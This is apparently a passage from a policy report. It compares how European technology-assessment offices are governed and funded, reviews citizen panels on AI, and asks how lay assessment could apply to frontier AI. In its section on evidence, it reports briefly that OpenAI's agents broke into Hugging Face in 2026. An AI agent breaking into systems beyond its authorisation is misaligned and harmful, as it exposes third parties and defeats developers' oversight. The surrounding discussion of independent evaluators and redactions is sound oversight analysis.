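The Bundestag has had a technology-assessment office since 1990 but doesn't employ the office's staff. It invites research institutes to bid for a contract, usually for five years, and the winner runs the office and is responsible for its scientific work. An institute in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has won every time, with changing partners.

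Committees and party groups in the Bundestag propose subjects. Each party group appoints a rapporteur for technology assessment, and the rapporteurs try to agree on which studies to commission. The chapter on Germany in *TA Practices in Europe* names this consensus principle as one reason for the office's success, along with continuity, neutrality, the right distance from parliament and going public "but carefully".

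Its example is a study of what would happen in a large, long power cut. The office did a preliminary study and then the main one, and discussed a draft of the report with the rapporteurs before a committee took up the results at a public meeting. By then each party group had a member who had helped choose the subject and had seen the draft, which must make it harder for a party to dismiss the result as its opponents' work.

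A contract gives the German office weak legal protection, because the Bundestag could end the office by not inviting new bids. But every few years, the renewal makes politicians decide whether they still want the service. The Danish Board, by contrast, asked for an evaluation in 2010 and 2011 and didn't get one. Tendering also means that if the Bundestag were dissatisfied with Karlsruhe, it could keep the office and choose another institute to run it.

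In practice there has been little sign of real competition. The two Danish members who ranked ways of paying the Foundation doubted that a tender would suit Denmark, because only one bidder could realistically win. The record in Germany, which has many more research institutes, suggests that such an arrangement can last over 35 years despite that problem.

### Offices inside academies

TA-SWISS is a foundation and one of six institutions in the network of Swiss academies. Its mandate comes from Article 11 of the federal research act, which gives the academies the task of identifying important developments early. The agreement between the Swiss research secretariat (SBFI) and the academies, *Leistungsvereinbarung (Rahmenvereinbarung)*, includes planned funding of CHF 216.1 million for the whole network from 2025 to 2028.

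TA-SWISS received CHF 1,955,817 (roughly €2.1 million) from the federal government in 2025, according to its annual report (*Jahresbericht*). That was 99 per cent of its income but only about 4 per cent of the sum planned for the network. Such dependence on one funder would normally put an office in danger, and the agreement doesn't guarantee the money, since the federal parliament still votes on the budget every year.

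If parliament cuts its contribution so far that the academies cannot meet their targets, the secretariat and the academies have to agree on new ones. The natural result is a smaller programme across six institutions. The Danish Board, by contrast, had its own budget line, which the negotiators of 2011 could remove entirely.

TA-SWISS also has politicians on its foundation board, though none are in office. Four of the six board members formerly served in the federal parliament or a cantonal government. A separate steering committee of 13 directs the content of the work. It includes a data protection expert, an anaesthetist and two science journalists, and six representatives of public institutions sit alongside the committee. Much of this depends on what the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences call the militia system, the Swiss custom of doing public work alongside an ordinary job.

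The Austrian institute belongs to the Academy of Sciences in Vienna, and its recent subjects include the future data infrastructure of the Austrian administration and what would still work without the internet. Ganzevles and van Est found that mainly science and government were involved in running it, so parliament has been one user among several. An institute with several clients can survive losing one, but it may have a weaker claim on the attention of parliament, which has other advisers and did not create the institute.

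The Dutch office began in 1986, the same year as the Danish Board, and became the Rathenau Institute in the 1990s. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences hosts it and the education ministry provides most of its money. It has changed its approach several times:

- In the 1980s it mainly commissioned research.
- In the 1990s it brought interested groups into its projects.
- From 1999 it put more effort into communicating with politicians and the public.
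- In 2004 it added a department that studies the Dutch science system itself.
- From 2006 it tried to bring trustworthiness and political impact closer together.

The department created in 2004 probably helped to secure the institute's future, because a ministry that funds universities and research can itself use studies of how they perform. The Danish Board had a similar ministry but offered it no comparable service.

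### Offices inside parliament

POST began in 1989 with donations because the British government would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. Its best-known product is a briefing of about four pages, which a member can read before a debate. Recent subjects include smart meters, deep-sea mining and old landfill sites, but also legal aid and children in care, which are hardly technology assessment in the Danish sense. This range suggests that members value POST as a general source of evidence, which gives it more users than a narrower office would have.

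France's office, OPECST, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who write its reports themselves with help from staff and outside scientists. Parliament can't abolish the office without taking a role away from its own members, but this arrangement also puts politicians in charge of the conclusions. After the 1998 conference on genetically modified crops, OPECST's president recommended against the lay panel's proposal for a citizens' commission.

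### Norway, the closest relative of the Danish Board

The Norwegian board has the same name as the Danish one, Teknologirådet. According to its annual report for 2024 (Teknologirådet, 2025), it was set up in 1999 on the initiative of the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, and the government laid down its statutes a year later. Its 15 members have backgrounds in technology, universities, business and civil society. They serve a four-year term, which can be renewed once, and choose the board's subjects and methods themselves.

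The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries gave the Norwegian Board of Technology NOK 13.0 million in 2024 (roughly €1.1 million), less than the Danish Board's last full grant of about €1.4 million. The Norwegian board had eight permanent staff and spent NOK 14.9 million against a total income of 13.1 million. That year it also held the presidency of EPTA and brought representatives of 27 parliaments to a conference in the Storting.

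On paper, the Norwegian office is less secure than the Danish one was. It has no Act of its own, is not part of an academy, and relies on a single ministry grant that budget negotiators could pick out for cutting as easily as the Danish negotiators did. But the board has regular users in parliament. It serves as secretariat to the Storting's technology group, a forum for members interested in the subject, and held four meetings for the group in 2024.

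Each January the Norwegian Board of Technology presents a short report on technological trends, which members use when they choose the group's subjects for the year. The report presented in 2024 covered robot taxis, proposals to dim sunlight and the political consequences of slimming drugs, and members from the Labour, Conservative, Centre and Liberal parties commented on it at the presentation. The board's *Tech trends for the Storting 2026* (2026) opens with satellites and weapons in space.

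In Denmark, demand for parliamentary hearings fell sharply in the years around the closure. The Norwegian meetings may be one reason the Storting still wants its board. Another is money, since Norwegian governments have had oil revenue and much less need to look for savings in small budget lines. A serious budget crisis would test the board's political support better than its 27 years so far have.

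### Lay panels in Norway and Switzerland

In 1996, before Norway had a board of technology, its national research ethics committees and Biotechnology Advisory Board held a full consensus conference on genetically modified food. The lay panel concluded that Norwegians did not need such food at the time, given the range and quality of what they could already buy. Norway has since kept genetically modified food almost entirely out of its shops.

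The Gene Technology Act of 1993 already required the authorities to consider whether a modified product would benefit society and support sustainable development, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The panel had in effect applied that test strictly. Its report may have helped officials who wanted to refuse applications, but it gave them no new reason to do so.

The Norwegian board now uses shorter procedures. In 2024 it held three with contributions from lay people or interested groups, including a citizens' workshop on rules for AI in election campaigns. It published the citizens' proposals in a separate report and took the subject to the Storting's technology group. The board therefore has a ready audience for citizens' proposals, which the organisers of one-off panels in Boston and London lacked.

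Switzerland held its first consensus conference in 1998, on electricity, and called the format a PubliForum. The panels were about twice the size of the Danish ones, partly because they drew citizens from the German-, French- and Italian-speaking regions. Unlike the Danes, the Swiss organisers had to provide interpreters.

TA-SWISS's public work in 2025 was lighter. After a study of plant-based substitutes for meat and milk, it joined Science et Cité, the academies' foundation for public dialogue, in running a stall called "Meat meets Science" at weekend markets, a sustainability festival in Bern and a science festival in Fribourg. Visitors could question the people behind the study and argue about eating meat. The stall probably reached people who would never agree to spend several weekends on a panel. But the experts had already finished their study, and passers-by had no time to choose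 witnesses or write recommendations.

The accounts also support this. TA-SWISS recorded CHF 6,422 in direct costs for participatory assessment in 2025, compared with CHF 126,353 for its study of new nuclear technologies. Salaries are recorded separately, and the CHF 241,330 in wages listed under participatory assessment seems to include work on newsletters and other communication. Even so, CHF 6,422 would not cover the travel, rooms and meals for a consensus conference. One year's accounts can't establish a trend, because an office may run a large panel only every few years.

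### What protects an office

Counting the Danish Board, the comparison covers ten offices, of which three lost their public funding and closed. Some features were clearly more common among the survivors:

| Possible protection | Had it and lasted | Had it and closed |
|---|---|---|
| An Act or decree of its own, passed by a parliament | France | OTA, Flanders, Denmark |
| A research institution as host | Netherlands, Switzerland, Austria, Germany | None |
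| A place inside parliament | United Kingdom, France | OTA, Flanders |
| A fixed-term contract | Germany | None |
| A formal role for members of several parties | Germany, United Kingdom, France | OTA, Flanders |

Having its own statute did little to help an office last. A statute protects an office from a minister acting alone, but parliaments closed all three offices, and a parliament can repeal an Act or withdraw the office's funding. The figures don't show that a statute is harmful, because parliaments may pass special Acts for the more ambitious offices, which then cost more or attract more opponents.

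Offices hosted by research organisations have the best record of lasting. The host employs the staff, gives them other work when a client leaves, and often receives the office's funding as part of a larger sum. Closing the office therefore saves little money and may start a dispute with an academy. But there are only four such cases, and the German office also had a contract and a cross-party procedure, so it is impossible to say how much the host contributed. A host can also shrink an office for its own reasons, without a vote in parliament.

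Whether cross-party support protects an office depends on what the members do. OTA's governing board was evenly balanced between the parties, yet the office closed within a year of a change of majority. In Germany the parties' rapporteurs choose the studies and discuss the drafts, and in Norway members come to meetings on subjects they have picked. This involvement gives them a reason to want to keep the office. OTA also had satisfied users, including Republicans, but too few of them were in the new majority to outweigh the promise to make cuts.

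Short products help explain POST's success, but speed alone doesn't determine whether an office lasts. Critics attacked OTA for taking two years over a report, yet TA-SWISS has lasted with projects that take about three, from the choice of subject to the press conference. TA-SWISS lessens the problem by choosing subjects early, and its 2019 study of egg freezing became useful again when the Swiss parliament took up the question years later. Politicians can also benefit from its work without waiting for a full report, because it writes one-page summaries, presents its results to parliamentary committees and invites the staff of party headquarters to lunchtime briefings, of which it held two in 2025.

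Lay participation does not seem to have protected offices from closure. Denmark had the strongest tradition of lay panels and Flanders gave society a formal share in its institute, and both offices closed in the same year. POST and the German office have relied mainly on experts and have lasted. But OTA had no lay participation and was the first to close, while Norway and Switzerland have kept some for more than two decades. The evidence is too weak to attribute the closures to lay panels.

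There is still a plausible reason why lay panels bring an office little security. A good briefing before a debate helps a member of parliament personally and soon. A lay panel mostly benefits its participants and public debate, and the participants have no vote on the office's budget.

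## What have public lay panels and technology-assessment offices done on AI so far?

Since 2022, organisers in at least five European countries have asked lay people for their views on AI. Most discussions were about AI in schools, workplaces and public services. Lay people have had much less say on frontier AI, for example on how much evidence of safety a company should produce before releasing its most capable model.

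### Britain

Manchester Metropolitan University began its Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. It wanted people from traditionally marginalised groups to meet the researchers and businesses that develop AI. It also wanted to build public trust in AI and repair negative perceptions, which it blamed on the media. Building trust is an awkward aim for an assessment, because a panel that found good reasons to distrust a product would have undermined it. The research council that funded the 1994 London conference had a similar aim.

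The People's Panel on AI, held in November 2023, was more closely linked to frontier AI. Connected by Data, a campaign organisation, brought 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a week of events around the British government's AI Safety Summit. The summit dealt with the risks of the most capable models, but the panel followed the Fringe events and took no part in the governments' talks.

In Scotland, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* makes the case for a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI. It cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60 per cent of adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey did not ask the same question about other areas, such as transport or tax, so it doesn't show whether people feel more excluded from decisions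 about AI than from other decisions.

### The Belgian panel of 2024

Belgium held a larger panel while it chaired the Council of the EU. The organisers wrote to 16,200 people and about one in 14 volunteered (1,170), close to the rate the Danish Board used to get. They chose 60 of the volunteers and deliberately took extra young people, so 23 panellists were aged 16 to 24. According to the Belgian Presidency's official report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), each panellist received €320 and could speak their own language throughout. Only three dropped out.

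The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Panellists tried 15 AI applications on the first weekend, discussed the effects on society on the second, and finished their text on the third.

They produced nine messages, on subjects from work and education to defence. Many are general, such as the wish that AI should help people without replacing them. The more specific proposals include these:

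- The EU should treat deepfakes as high risk. The panel was surprised to learn that the AI Act, the EU's new law on AI, rated them as low risk.
- Regulators should weigh an AI system's benefit to society against its environmental cost, and fine suppliers whose systems fail the test.
- The EU should be able to check the data that companies use to train their models, and to force misused systems off the market.
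- Willing countries should start a global agreement on AI and let others join later, as happened with landmines.
- In medicine and other high-risk areas, people should take part throughout a decision and not just approve it at the end.

The panel admitted that it had not reached a developed position on economic power, evidently because three weekends were too short for nine themes. It thought that a few mostly non-European companies had too much of this power, and suggested a universal basic income and a tax on profits from AI as possible responses to the economic changes. It asked for a separate citizens' panel to deal with the subject properly.

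Petit and Oleart (2026) are much more critical in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They observed the sessions and concluded that the organisers had used citizens to legitimise a policy that was already settled. The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act 11 weeks before the first weekend. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart noted that trade unions and critical digital-rights groups were absent. The organisers told them that they had changed the selection of experts for the last weekend to restore the balance, because participants had become very critical of AI in the early sessions. When a participant asked why a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel, a moderator cut the question short.

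The change of experts is the most serious of these points. Danish lay panels were partly protected from it because they helped choose their experts.

The Belgian organisers also did not explain how AI works, because they considered the citizens' expertise to be "social and human, not technological". They started from what participants thought and felt about AI, to avoid imposing a framework. But Petit and Oleart found that the early discussions lacked a shared understanding of the subject. Participants received a list of books, films and television series, including a book by the president of Microsoft and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*.

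Petit and Oleart are less convincing when they write that the panel's visions favoured investment and competitiveness and paid little attention to environmental and social effects. One of the panel's nine messages is entirely about AI's ecological footprint, another calls monopolies unsustainable, and the demand on deepfakes directly contradicts the AI Act. A statement carried by Press Club Brussels acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. The panel could disagree with EU policy but, like the Boston panel of 1997, it had no pending decision to influence.

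Officials responded warmly. A representative of the Belgian foreign ministry promised to pass the text on to politicians, and the federal government and EU institutions gave feedback at a ceremony in May. The vice-president of the European Commission responsible for democracy congratulated the 60 citizens and said they had proved "yet again that deliberation with citizens works". This praise was for the method and could have applied to almost any set of recommendations. Belgium meant the text to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which governments adopted in June. Any influence would be hard to detect, because many others were also asking the EU to invest in AI and protect European values.

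### Denmark: a hearing, a youth dialogue and citizen labs

On 3 and 4 February 2024, 356 Danes met at a hotel in Nyborg to discuss AI. The foundation TrygFonden organised the hearing with the Danish digital ministry. They used the deliberative poll, a method that the American political scientist James Fishkin introduced in 1988. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced material, discuss it in groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. The method avoids the consensus conference's tiny panel and hidden dissent, because the group is large enough to report meaningful percentages and participants do not have to agree on a text. However, the organisers write the questions on which the main results depend.

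The four subjects were work, welfare services, digital security, and media and democracy. TrygFonden's *Afrapportering på folkehøring* (2024) reports that 88 per cent of participants called themselves supporters of AI at the end, 20 percentage points more than at recruitment, and that 80 per cent wanted the public sector to use more of it. They also became more worried about digital fraud and misinformation, and most wanted legislation and ethical guidelines.

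The consultancy that wrote up the results often calls the participants "the Danes", because it takes them to represent what the population would think after learning about AI. The participants' opinions at recruitment were close to those of a larger representative group, which gives this some support. But at most 1.4 per cent of the more than 25,000 people who received the first questionnaire attended the hearing. People aged 60 or over made up 47 per cent of participants, compared with 33 per cent of adult Danes. The Copenhagen region supplied 19 per cent of participants, when a proportionate share would have been 32 per cent. The organisers acknowledged that ethnic minorities and people with fewer resources were also underrepresented.

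The later questionnaires went only to participants, so there is no comparison group. The hearing probably did change minds, since national opinion is unlikely to have moved 20 points in a few weeks, but it is less clear which part of the hearing changed them. The programme included demonstrations of AI as well as discussion, and a good demonstration may make people keener on a technology without making them better judges of it. "Supporter of AI" is also a vague label, which could cover both a person who likes automatic translation and one who wants far more powerful models.

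Democracy X worked with the Data Ethics Council, a public advisory body, to run a dialogue about generative AI, with support from TrygFonden. *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI* (Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025) reports the answers of 361 young people, with an average age of 18.6, who took part through a digital platform at their schools and colleges. The authors state that the group was not representative, and 222 of the participants lived in Southern Denmark.

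Just over half of the participants found generative AI helpful in their education, and 45 per cent described their schooling as pressured and AI as a way to cope with deadlines. Some suggested letting students ask teachers for more time, because many used AI for assignments out of stress. The students' point about workload is a good example of what lay people can add, because adults had mostly discussed AI in schools as a matter of cheating and exam rules.

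Half of the participants asked for more knowledge and a clear public position on generative AI, a fifth wanted rules, and a tenth wanted deepfakes banned or regulated. Most did not want to use AI for emotional support. The Folketing's committee on children and education received the report, so Democracy X can still get citizens' views to parliament, at least when a foundation helps.

In its current AI project, which runs from February to December 2026, Democracy X is working with the research centre CAISA to find out what citizens hope for and fear from an AI assistant that the state will build into its digital services, according to EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*. Citizens will be asked to suggest values and principles for developing the assistant. As in the 2003 conference on environmental economics, the organisers are asking on what terms people would accept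 something the government already plans to use. The labs have one clear advantage over the Belgian panel, because someone is building the assistant and can still change it.

### Norway and French-speaking Switzerland

The Norwegian Board of Technology is the clearest example of an established assessment office that involves lay people in its work on AI. Besides its 2024 workshop on election campaigns, it invited 26 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in public services. Its *Citizen workshop* describes three cases that the board invented for the participants: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and a system that predicts which young people will need help.

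The participants were broadly positive and gave the authorities eight pieces of advice. Some of it was predictable, such as protecting people's data, but they also advised starting where mistakes would have small consequences, being cautious with predictions about individuals, and spending any savings on better services. An official could use these points to decide which of the three systems to try first. Staff wrote the cases and led the five discussion groups, so the citizens had less control than a Danish lay panel has, but the workshop was much easier to organise.

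In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center (2025), at the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a four-day citizens' assembly for the French-speaking region. The organisers linked it to AI's effects on work, health, education, privacy and democracy. An AI research centre can easily find people to explain the technology, but it also has an interest in how the public sees its field, so TA-SWISS would have been a more neutral host.

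### How close the panels came to frontier AI

Many people who use AI every day use a frontier model, so the subjects overlap. A student who asks ChatGPT to summarise a biology text may be using one of the most capable systems available. But how students should use such a system is a different question from whether a company should be allowed to build a more powerful one, or what to do if a model helps someone carry out a serious attack.

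| Exercise | Participants | Main subjects | Nearest point to frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Nine themes, from work to defence | Cyberattacks, weapons, training data, global agreements |
| Danish hearing, 2024 | 356 | Work, welfare, digital security, media and democracy | New forms of digital crime |
| Danish youth dialogue, 2025 | 361 | Learning, deepfakes, relationships | Deepfakes |
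| Norwegian workshop | 26 | Pregnancy, mental health, help for young people | None |

The Belgian panel went furthest. It wanted humans to remain responsible for decisions in war. Its text opens with a panellist's poem that compares AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. Its proposals on training data and on removing systems from the market could apply to frontier developers. But none of its nine messages deals with AI systems that escape human control or help people make biological weapons.

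One likely reason is that organisers choose subjects on which their own government can act. A Norwegian ministry can decide whether to offer an AI psychologist, but it has little power over a company in California. Another likely reason is the belief that lay people should stay away from technical matters. Yet the Danish panel on genetically modified foods could judge technical questions because experts had explained the science to it. The Belgian organisers chose not to have experts do this for AI.

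### Expert assessments and new councils

Experts have done most of the assessment offices' work on AI. TA-SWISS published a broad study of AI in 2020, before the current generation of chatbots. The Rathenau Institute studied generative AI in 2023, and EPTA's members wrote their 2024 joint report on AI and democracy. In 2025, GAO assessed generative AI's environmental and human effects.

The Norwegian board has an expert group on AI alongside its lay workshops. Naomi Lintvedt, a member of the group, argues in Digi.no's *Teknologirådet*, a Norwegian news report, that Norway should prepare its own legislation but does not yet need separate rules for AI products. So the board has experts advise on the law and citizens advise on services. This division is practical, but the citizens' workshop also raised legal questions, such as how far the state may go in predicting a young person's future.

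European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026) announces a June 2026 workshop by STOA, the European Parliament's technology-assessment panel, on how AI tools could help citizens understand and influence EU policy. AI might make participation cheaper, for example by translating between panellists, but using it to consult citizens does not in itself give them a say over AI.

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a scientific advisory panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Qubit's *Megalakult az ENSZ új AI-testülete, ami a mesterséges intelligencia hatásait vizsgálja majd*, a Hungarian report based on a *Nature* news article, says the panel has 40 researchers from 37 countries. The panel is meant to give early warnings and produce reports for policy makers, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It will cover AI's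 economic, social and cultural effects as well as safety.

The UN panel has no lay members. That is reasonable for a body whose task is to establish what researchers know, such as how fast AI is improving. But its remit also includes questions of value. Researchers can estimate how many jobs AI may replace, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how a society should weigh those jobs against cheaper services.

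The Czech government's new council for AI will coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for major government decisions, with the prime minister as chair, according to the Czech news site Lupa.cz. The members are unpaid. Those named so far come from universities and business, and include the rector of the Czech Technical University and the founders of two technology companies. The government's commissioner for AI says the members will tell the government about the Czech AI scene's most serious problems. They can take a problem straight to the prime minister, access the Danish Board never had. But people who lose work to AI or are treated unfairly by an AI system have no obvious representative on the council. Even the Danish Board's governing body, which was not a lay panel, had seats for trade unions and adult education.

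### What Denmark has now

The Danish government announced four AI initiatives in December 2024, in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024): a task force to spread AI through the public sector, a research centre on AI in society, a platform for Danish language models, and free access to Danish text for training them. In the foreword, the government wrote that society should worry more about doing too little with AI than about doing a little too much. It counted Danes' generally positive attitude among the advantages the country should keep and use.

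The task force belongs jointly to the government and the associations of municipalities and regions. According to the editorial *Redaktionelt forord* (2026) in the Danish journal *Samfundsøkonomen*, the task force set a target in 2025 of freeing 30,000 full-time posts in the public sector by 2035. The government gave it DKK 30.6 million for 2025 to 2027, or 10.2 million a year, which in nominal terms is almost exactly what the Board received in its last full year.

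The research centre is closer to the old Board. It combines technical knowledge with social, political and ethical questions, and does independent research on generative AI, including monitoring and evaluation. But its advice is for public authorities and companies that want to use AI responsibly. None of the four initiatives gives anyone the task of assessing AI for the Folketing or holding a public debate on it. The centre has DKK 50.7 million through 2027, of which 30 million comes from the research reserve. The Board's closure helped finance that reserve in 2012.

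In December 2023 Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party and others proposed an independent AI supervisor under the data protection authority. Such a supervisor checks whether AI systems follow the law, whereas a technology board like the Danish one also asks what the law should be. A committee majority recommended rejecting the proposal in May 2024, according to Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om oprettelse af et uafhængigt tilsyn* (2024). The Conservatives pointed out that the government's digital agency already had a supervisory unit. Of the three parties whose members had created the Board in the 1980s, only the Socialist People's Party supported the proposal, while the Social Democrats and Social Liberals were in the majority against it.

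No party seems to have proposed restoring a public technology board. In *Denmark gets its first technology-focused government*, IDA, the Danish engineers' association, counts 51 mentions of AI in the new government's platform and none in the 2022 platform. IDA welcomes plans for a digital health assistant, a strategy for AI in education and greater digital sovereignty, and calls for citizens to take part in developing new technology. Its account doesn't mention a technology board, either as a government promise or as a request of its own.

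## Which lessons carry over to a permanent public assessment of frontier AI?

A parliament that wanted permanent public assessment of frontier AI could copy much of the Danish Act of 1995, which covered technology in general, but the Board's working conditions would be harder to reproduce. Its lay panels judged technologies that changed over years, heard experts who could speak freely, and wrote for a parliament with power over the farms, laboratories and insurers concerned. Frontier AI changes within months, private companies hold much of the evidence, and most parliaments have little power over those companies. Money and public support, the Board's weak points, would be at least as hard to secure.

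### Speed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into an index of what language models can do. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, led the index for almost a year. From February 2024 through June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change several times during one consensus conference:

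| Procedure | Length | Changes of lead in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From the first preparatory weekend to the conference | 2 months | About 1 |
| Faster conference, including planning | 7 months | About 4 |
| Full conference, including planning | 12 months | About 7 |
| Typical OTA report | 2 years | About 15 |

The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of lead, even one within the margin of error, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A company can also overtake its own model, as OpenAI did in December 2024 when o1 replaced o1-mini. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the steps from one leader to the next have shrunk. A panel discussing AI in schools would not have to start again each time the lead changed.

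But some changes matter within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. A panel that began recruiting in April would barely have held its first weekend by June.

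Lay panels therefore can't decide whether a particular model is safe to release. They can judge questions that outlast the model. Sclove reports that the Danish Board looked for topics of intermediate scope, broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. For AI, a single model is like the single chemical, and "How should AI develop in Europe?", which the Belgian panel of 2024 had to answer, is like the national strategy. These questions lie in between:

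- How much evidence of safety should a company publish before it releases its most capable model?
- Whom should it tell about a serious incident, and how soon?
- How much of the work of building the next model may it hand over to AI?

None of these questions goes out of date in seven weeks, though new facts can change a sensible answer. The Danish panel on genetically modified foods allowed for this by asking for time-limited licences. An AI panel could similarly attach conditions, such as stricter testing once evaluators can no longer rule out a particular danger.

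A permanent body could also recall the same panel after six months and ask whether its advice still holds. The Board returned to gene technology several times, but always with a new panel. Recalling a panel would be much harder for an organiser who had raised money for a single event. The speed of AI is therefore, on balance, a reason to make the assessment permanent, provided that experts deal with the urgent cases.

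### Evidence

The experts who advised the Board's lay panels were generally free to say what they knew, and many worked unpaid. Sclove warned in 2010 that company secrecy could leave policy makers and citizens several years behind businesses in learning about new technology. With frontier AI, outside experts may also lack access to the technology itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind Anthropic's faster progress are unreleased internal models, so a professor advising a Danish panel could not test them.

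In 2026 a few outsiders got more access. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

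In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

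METR had already been working at Anthropic on a separate study, and such access let it learn things that outsiders could hardly have learned from published documents. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also judged that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

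But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

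His worry about other developers is serious, since publishing a way to speed up progress could increase the risk METR was studying. But a lay panel would still be in an awkward position, because a METR researcher would have to tell it that the best evidence exists and then decline to describe it. In 2003, by contrast, the environmental economists had to defend their discount rates in front of the citizens.

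OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

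Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance. NPR reported both statements in a story that Head Topics reprinted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

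Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, an engineer at a frontier developer has more to lose by testifying before a lay panel than a Danish professor had.

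Only a public authority can compel a company to hand over evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, and the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies place on the EU market, so the Commission's authority over models used only inside a company is much less certain.

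A national body without such powers could still learn a lot from open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. For a question meant to stay relevant for several years, evidence from a model four months behind may be good enough. It would show what such systems can do, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic supervises its own agents.

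On that subject the panel would have to rely on what the companies and their evaluators agreed to tell it. It could put its questions to the companies in writing and publish their refusals along with their answers. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A public body should ask its witnesses for the same information. The panel on genetically modified foods admitted gaps in its evidence and still made useful recommendations. An AI panel could do the same, though it would probably have to admit gaps more often.

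### Who could act on the advice?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. The Folketing could exclude animals from a Danish research programme in 1987, but it cannot restrict a training run in California. A Danish panel that recommended a pause in building more capable models would be addressing people who had not asked for its advice, as the organisers of World Wide Views on Global Warming were in 2009.

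The advice is more likely to matter if the organisers choose a question that the addressee can decide:

| Addressee | What it can control | A suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| A national parliament in Europe | Public purchases, schools, health care, the government's position in the EU | What must a developer disclose before a public authority uses its model? |
| EU institutions | Access to the European market | How much outside testing should a model need before release? |
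| California's legislature or the US Congress | The developers themselves | When must a company stop using a model internally after an incident? |

A national parliament has more influence than its country's size suggests, because it can work through the EU. Danish ministers need a mandate from the Folketing's European Affairs Committee before they negotiate important EU laws. Danish concerns about herbicide use on genetically modified crops reached the EU in a similar way. A panel's advice on outside testing could also reach the EU this way, as the position of one of 27 member states.

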